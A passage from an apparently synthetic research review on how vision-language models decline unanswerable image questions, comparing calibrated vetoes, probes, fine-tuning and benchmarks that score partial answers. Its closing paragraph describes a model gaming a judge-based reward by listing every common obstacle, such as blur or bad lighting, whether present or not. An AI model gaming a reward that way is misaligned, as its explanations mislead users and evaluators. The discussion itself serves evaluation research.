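CLIP-UP EmbLoRA, an earlier method that trains the model with an added signal of how well image and text match, lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 0.4 points. The model lost 62 correct answers, and although corrections to other answers offset most of these losses, a user who relied on one of the 62 would still notice.

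Zhang used 183 clusters of related images to calibrate the version that allows no losses. If a new cluster is of the same kind, it is no more likely than any of the others to contain the correct answer with the lowest score, so the chance of losing any of its correct answers to the threshold is at most 1 in 184, or about 0.5%. This guarantee does not cover photographs from a different source or the version with a 0.5% budget.

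On new science diagrams, ordinary fine-tuning did better than before. The fine-tuned model declined 71.0% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 66.1% for ReFrain with the 0.5% budget. It lost only four correct answers and corrected five errors, while ReFrain lost no correct answers but can't correct errors. ReFrain was weakest when the image didn't match the question, declining 33.7% of those cases, compared with 49.4% for the fine-tuned model.

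Zhang also replaced his probe with BICR, which estimates whether an answer is right. BICR predicted errors well, with an AUROC of 0.904, but at the same budget it led the model to decline 58.2% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 74.1% for a probe trained on answerability. The two probes differ in other ways, but the gap is consistent with BICR's earlier weakness on questions that didn't match the image.

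None of Zhang's comparisons involves reinforcement learning. He classes VL-Calibration and *To Answer or Not to Answer?*, by Jian, Wu and colleagues (2026), with the methods that retrain the model, but tested neither in this setting. A reward for declining should have to beat a frozen model with a calibrated veto, just as a reward for stated confidence should have to beat Platt scaling. The multiple-choice format makes the veto easy to apply, but vetoing a whole description of the flock would also remove the model's report of the 31 birds it could count.

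### When a hedged answer is better than none

Declining helps most when the possible readings of an image call for different actions and a mistake could do serious harm. If the capsules might be vitamins or someone's prescription medicine, even a well-calibrated "70% likely to be vitamins" does not justify taking one, and people often act on hedged answers anyway. But someone who wants a rough idea of the flock's size can use "between 31 and 45", and is unlikely to come to harm if the true number is 50.

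The best reply often answers part of a question and declines the rest, such as "I can see 31 birds in open sky, but the tree hides others, so I can't give a total." *Knowing What Not to Answer* introduces a benchmark for requests that mix answerable parts with parts a model should decline. For medical images, *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* treats clarification as a third option. Replies that go beyond a plain refusal matter especially to blind users. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024) used 600 of their questions from VizWiz, 38% of them labelled unanswerable. "The label is facing away from the camera" is more useful to a blind user than "I can't read the label", because the user then knows to turn the tin round.

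Most evaluations classify replies as either answering or declining, so they differ in how they treat partial answers. *Long-Form Answers* counts a reply as declining if any sentence expresses an inability to answer. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which uses physics questions about videos, counts a hedged reply as an answer if the model still commits to one, and Suresh and colleagues do the same for still images. The reply about 31 birds could count as declining in one study and as an attempted answer in another.

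HumblePRM's main rubric has a similar gap. If asked how to store the capsules, a model could reply, "Keep them dry and out of children's reach, and don't take any until a pharmacist has identified them." That advice is sound whichever reading is right, and more useful than a refusal. But it fits neither of the rubric's two labels, because it doesn't treat the scene as clearly safe or unsafe, and it doesn't decline either.

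A reward for partial answers would need to score the model's description of what is visible separately from its account of what is missing. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) already evaluates the second part. One judge decides whether the model declined for lack of visual evidence, and another checks the explanation against a reference that states what is missing. If a trainer used such a judge as a reward, a model could pass by listing every common obstacle, from blur to bad lighting. The trainer would also have to penalise the model for listing obstacles that are not in the image. If a tree blocks the view, for example, the model would earn credit for mentioning the tree but lose it for also citing bad lighting.
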